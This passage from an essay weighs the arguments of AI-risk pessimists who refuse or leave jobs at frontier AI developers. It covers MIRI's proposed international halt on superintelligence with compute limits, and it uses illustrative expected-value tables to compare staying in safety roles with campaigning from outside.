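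## Pessimists who refuse these jobs, and where the reasoning divides

People who turn down jobs at frontier developers, or never apply, leave less of a public record than those who quit, because they have no resignation to announce. The best-known refusers argue that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the institute that Hubinger left for Anthropic. He put the chance that AI would kill the reporter interviewing him at 99.5%, according to *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article. He gave no date or condition, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the next decade. Hubinger gave only a lower bound, but nothing he has said suggests a figure close to Yudkowsky's.

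Nate Soares, MIRI's president, claims that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, which is also the message of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wants the United States, China and other countries to work together to stop it. He defends this proposal in a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Soares, 2025, *Will AI Kill Us All?*).

His advice to people inside the companies is milder than the book might suggest. In a 2025 online argument with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, he asked alignment researchers who think the race is insane and that the world should stop it to say so whenever they discuss their research in public. He did not say that all of them should quit, but if their employer forbids such statements, he would rather they quit and said why. He noted that Hubinger could apparently say such things and keep his job. His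 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* likewise urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often".

One forum author always answers "No" when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier developer, and calls helping with capability research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". This author wants worried people to stay in the field, and suggests policy work at places like MIRI or RAND, or technical work at METR or Redwood Research. Another forum author tells staff to quit now, arguing that the company will corrupt them and that one worried person among a thousand colleagues has no influence on it. Neither author gives a probability of catastrophe.

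### The argument for refusing

Pessimists who refuse these jobs mainly argue that nobody will solve alignment in time at the current pace, so only a halt to frontier development can prevent a catastrophe. In their view, people can push for a halt better from outside the companies, and anyone who joins lends talent and respectability to work that has to stop.

People who take the danger seriously disagree most about the first part. One critic replied to the forum author that even a 20% chance of developers aligning superintelligence would justify working for one of them, because a motivated person might raise the chance to 20.01%. That would lower the risk by 100 per million, far more than the safety jobs in the earlier examples would. A defender of the author answered that the chance is much lower than 20%, and that the new employee might speed the company up and leave everyone else less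 time.

The numbers reflected a technical disagreement. The critic expects successful alignment to look like normal work on deep learning, in which researchers watch how a model behaves, work out how its training produced that behaviour, and adjust the training of the next one. The defender, who claimed no technical expertise, doubted that more of the work that produces black boxes and power-seeking systems would fix them. Which view someone accepts affects whether they think a safety team is making progress or just keeping busy.

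The second part, about pushing for a halt from outside, depends on how freely insiders can speak. The DeepMind researcher told Soares that anyone who kept calling the race insane in interviews would probably lose permission to give them, and might be fired for repeatedly defying such a ban. He considered this normal for a large company. He also admitted that podcast listeners may draw wrong conclusions about his views, which he thought was a real drawback but justified by his influence inside. Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, often without being able to name anything worth fearing.

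Soares thinks this silence matters because politicians notice it. He says several elected officials have told him, in effect, that if the people building AI really wanted everyone to stop, they would say so.

The forum author adds three reasons to doubt plans to stay and raise the alarm later. Companies will show the most alarming evidence only to senior staff. A whistleblower gets only one chance, because the company will keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. And there may never be a single piece of evidence clear enough to convince outsiders, so she may keep waiting for better evidence until it's too late.

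Events in September 2026 count against part of this. The warning that reached the most people came from Coxon, who had just left, and from Hubinger and Marks, who stayed in their jobs. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Fortune (2026) describes the political response as more immediate and more bipartisan than after any of four earlier warnings. Yudkowsky had been saying much the same for two decades. Insiders were evidently better messengers, at least on that occasion, and they didn't need a secret document. But their arguments came from outsiders. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a few weeks later also suggests that not every developer is as tolerant as Anthropic was.

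### The agreement MIRI would rather work on

Pessimists who refuse these jobs need something better to do, and MIRI's staff have described in detail what they think that is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

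A halt would require everyone to take part. By one estimate, if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The agreement would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

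| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The agreement's limits are strict enough to ban a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Training that Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

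To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and to track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many small companies and university departments as well as large companies.

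The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²,

which is barely above the level at which anyone would have to ask permission. Limits on computing alone would therefore stop working within a few years. They call the research ban unfortunate but necessary, and think it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

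They admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology and the United States' lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian rule. Carlsmith also worries about the last of these. They argue that the current course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and should be enough to justify the agreement, so the reader doesn't have to accept Yudkowsky's 99.5%. Hubinger's estimate would therefore be high enough to support their policy. But a researcher could accept the policy and still think she'd do more good at Anthropic, because whether governments should stop a project is a separate question from where she can be most useful until they do.

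### Whether a halt is achievable

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving towards a full halt as support grows. This staged approach is more plausible, but it takes time, and they also warn that delay makes a halt harder. Their rules control training. If AI systems that can do much of AI research already exist, governments would also have to control how people use them. The July comments from Anthropic's pretraining team suggest such systems are getting closer.

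The politics have changed since they wrote. Axios reports that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Several developers now talk about slowing down, but Trump and Amodei both oppose a pause. A decades-long global halt still looks unlikely to begin in the next few years, though less absurd than in 2025.

A small chance of a halt can still justify working on one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that world leaders seriously negotiate a halt within a decade, that having a carefully prepared draft raises the chance of an agreement that works by one percentage point, and that such an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 points (all these figures are invented). The draft would then lower the risk by

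0.20 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0006, or 600 per million.

Four people share the main credit for MIRI's proposal, so that reduction in risk would come to 150 per million each, much more than for the safety jobs in the earlier examples. But if the draft raised the chance of a working agreement by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the reduction would be 1.5 per million each. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. A refuser who objects that safety researchers can't show that their work helps can't show that her own does either.

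Soares partly answers this by saying that the case for speaking out holds even if a full halt isn't feasible, because leaders who understand the danger will respond to it somewhat more sensibly. Outside work could therefore do some good without a halt. His argument also weakens the claim that only a halt helps, since a somewhat more sensible response might include better rules for companies that keep building.

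Each side tends to be hopeful only about the problem it wants to work on. The author who wants staff to quit says that coordination is tractable and alignment isn't, citing nuclear non-proliferation treaties. A critic replied that getting countries to give up AI would be harder than any previous treaty of that kind, because AI is enormously valuable to the economy as well as to armies. The critic's argument is stronger, but it shows only that a halt is difficult, and aligning superintelligence on a deadline is also difficult and has no precedent.

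### What refusal costs a company

When asked what would happen if worried employees left en masse, the author who wants staff to quit expected almost nothing to change at the companies. If that's right, those employees are adding almost nothing to the companies' progress, and the third part of the argument for refusing, that joining helps a company build something dangerous, is much weaker. The remaining argument is that people who leave could speak and campaign more freely.

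Another participant thought this was hard to reconcile with the salaries, since companies don't usually pay so much for people who make no difference. The best reply was that such people may be very good at helping a company make money without making it any safer. That is plausible, and it suggests that refusals hurt a company most in capability roles. If only 20,000 people in the world can do frontier research, 500 refusals would remove 2.5% of them, and probably a larger share of the talent, since the companies compete hardest for the best researchers.

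Refusing a safety role works differently. Soares thinks that the presence of alignment researchers is one of the main things that makes the race look acceptable, and that if they all resigned and said why, policymakers would be much more likely to realise that something was badly wrong. The DeepMind researcher doubted this because many engineers already work on getting models to do what users want, and a company could easily present them to politicians as its alignment team. He may well be right about a quiet departure, but a mass resignation with a public explanation would be much harder to cover up that way.

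A single refusal would have none of that effect, so this is mostly an argument for refusing together. One capability researcher at Anthropic wrote in 2025, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement on the current course. The researcher would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other developers felt the same way and would act on it, but didn't believe such coalitions existed. About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the mildly worded letter of July 2026 on the day of its release, so this condition was still far from met.

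People who refuse these jobs can also affect who applies for them. One critic who thinks safety researchers shouldn't join these companies complained to 80,000 Hours about listing their vacancies on its job board. The organization removed two and defended listing the rest, saying that working at a frontier developer can be the best step for some of its readers.

### What a halt would buy time for

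Carlsmith agrees with the refusers that restraint is extremely important, but he argues that the point of a halt is usually to allow time for research into making advanced AI safe. If nobody does that research, the world will be no better prepared when the halt ends. He knows that some people imagine a pause so long that it wouldn't depend on such progress, but he doesn't think humanity should "be betting the house" on one.

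MIRI's own proposal supports him. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Someone has to build that field. Yudkowsky is less interested in the current field. He said in an interview that alignment won't be solved in a few years, and that he would hope to use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve it.

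Carlsmith's reply rebuts the view that technical work is pointless, but it doesn't establish that the work has to happen inside a frontier developer. A developer's main advantage is that its staff can study the newest models before anyone else. If a halt stopped it from training new ones, outside researchers with access to the same models could catch up. Someone who refuses these jobs can therefore accept everything Carlsmith says and do alignment research at a non-profit.

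Scher and colleagues also consider whether a short pause might be enough if AI systems did the alignment research, which is roughly the plan Marks describes. They concede that it might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they argue that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones are more dangerous to build. People would also need good reason to trust the systems, or a way to get useful work from ones they didn't trust. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, lists nearly the same difficulties. He says the plan is nowhere near good enough but is more promising than some prominent critics think.

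### The premises side by side

The table shows what some stayers, leavers and refusers have said about five premises that might explain their choices.

| Person | Risk estimate | Can anyone solve alignment in time? | Prospects of a halt or slowdown | Trust in the employer | Moral weight of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, stayer (safety) | More than 10% in the next decade | No plan yet, and not clearly on track | Signed the July letter | Thinks Anthropic is trying its best | Not stated |
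| Marks, stayer (safety) | No figure; extinction possible within years | Nothing robust yet; AI may align its successors | Signed the letter; says many staff desperately want to slow down | Says commercial incentives and rivalry drive developers | Not stated |
| Carlsmith, stayer (safety) | Double-digit; no date | Needs luck or help from AI | Wants restraint, but wouldn't rely on it alone | More than in some rivals; doubtful when safety is very costly | Some such jobs are right, even at a harmful company |
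| Benton, leaver (safety) | No figure; humanity may not survive | Didn't call his research useless | Needs political will, and so more openness | Thinks competition makes every developer underspend on safety | Not stated |
| Coxon, leaver (pretraining) | No figure; extinction possible this decade | Too little time left, he said in November | More viable after the Hugging Face attack | Saw no compromise on safety, but expected it | High; a private company shouldn't make this gamble |
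| Yudkowsky and Soares, refusers | 99.5% (Yudkowsky); near certain if anyone builds it (both) | No | Difficult, but the only acceptable course | Beside the point if any builder would kill everyone | High for staff who hide their views (Soares) |
| Forum author who always answers "No", refuser | No figure | No developer is on track | Thinks it foolish to dismiss | None; thinks every major developer would fail to notice and stop | Very high for capability work |

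Hubinger, Marks and Coxon all think that AI could kill everyone fairly soon and that nobody knows how to prevent it. Hubinger and Marks, who stayed in their jobs, had both signed a letter asking for ways to slow down. The Next Web describes their situation as a trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, Coxon responds that people shouldn't assume they have to keep running because the race has started. But Marks also wants to slow the race, so the two don't differ on that either.

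Hubinger and Coxon differ somewhat in how much they trust Anthropic. Hubinger credits it with trying its best, while Coxon expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. Their jobs differ much more, since Hubinger and Marks work on making models safer and Coxon worked on making them more capable. When Coxon later wondered whether he should have stayed, he imagined himself in a safety role. The comparison therefore can't show how Coxon would have chosen in Marks's job, or Marks in Coxon's.

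Benton is the closer match because he did safety research, as Hubinger does. The two seem to differ in how much they expect from work outside the company.

### Changing one belief at a time

An invented example can separate beliefs that tend to occur together in real people. Suppose a safety job lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 per million if alignment research can succeed in time, but also raises it by 2 per million, whether or not the research can succeed, by helping the company. The job then lowers the risk by a net 8 per million if alignment research can succeed in time and raises it by 2 per million if it can't. Suppose also that campaigning from outside lowers the risk by 8 per million if a halt is achievable and does nothing otherwise.

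| Chance that research can succeed in time | Chance that a halt is achievable | Safety job, per million | Outside campaign, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 20% | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50% | −1.0 | 4.0 |

The job is better in the first two rows and the campaign in the last two. With these figures, losing faith in alignment research is enough to make someone refuse the job, but gaining hope in a halt is not. A different guess about the campaign could change that. If the campaign lowered the risk by 12 per million where a halt is achievable, it would beat the job in the second row by 6 to 5.

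People in the second row are the most likely to disagree with colleagues who share their fears. If one of them came to think her company would use only half her results, her job would lower the risk by 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5 per million, and she should leave and campaign instead. Hubinger and Benton may both be near this row, where a modest difference in trust or outside opportunities would explain their choices.

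Someone in pretraining with the same beliefs would reach a different answer. If her work lowers the risk by 0.5 per million where research can succeed, but raises it by 5 per million whether or not research can succeed, then on balance her job raises the risk in every row, by 4.65 per million in the first. This fairly describes Coxon's position if he was about as hopeful as Marks. These calculations do not use the total risk.

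### A much higher estimate

Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk does not by itself explain his refusal. The same progress, measured in log-odds, lowers the risk by about an eighteenth as much at 99.5% as at 10%, but this is as true of his campaign for a halt as of a job at Anthropic.

He refuses because of the reasoning behind his estimate. He thinks nobody will find adequate methods in time, which makes him nearly certain of catastrophe unless people stop, and also makes a safety job look useless. Someone else could reach 99.5% because she believes that known safety measures would work but the companies will ignore them. She would then have an excellent reason to join one and get the measures adopted.

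People with high estimates of the risk sometimes favour staying. When a forum post urged staff at AI companies to quit, one reader disagreed, despite putting the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%. The reader thought that a replacement would do the capability work almost as well and care far less about the danger, and argued that worried staff would do better to stay until many of them could press their bosses for a pause. The replacement argument has the same weaknesses here as in any capability role, but the reader's position did not rest on a belief that the risk is low.

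A low estimate of the risk of catastrophe doesn't oblige a researcher to take or keep one of these jobs. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could decline a safety job because she has a better project elsewhere, or because she thinks it wrong to help a company that imposes such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

Moral weight is the hardest premise to compare, because most stayers say little about it. One stayer who discusses the stakes, and who works on capabilities at Anthropic, believes this work reduces the risk on balance but sees about a 25% chance that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". The job is still worth doing in expectation if the other 75% of outcomes are good enough. A refuser could accept those odds and still think that a one-in-four chance of immensely harming other people is too high to take without asking them.
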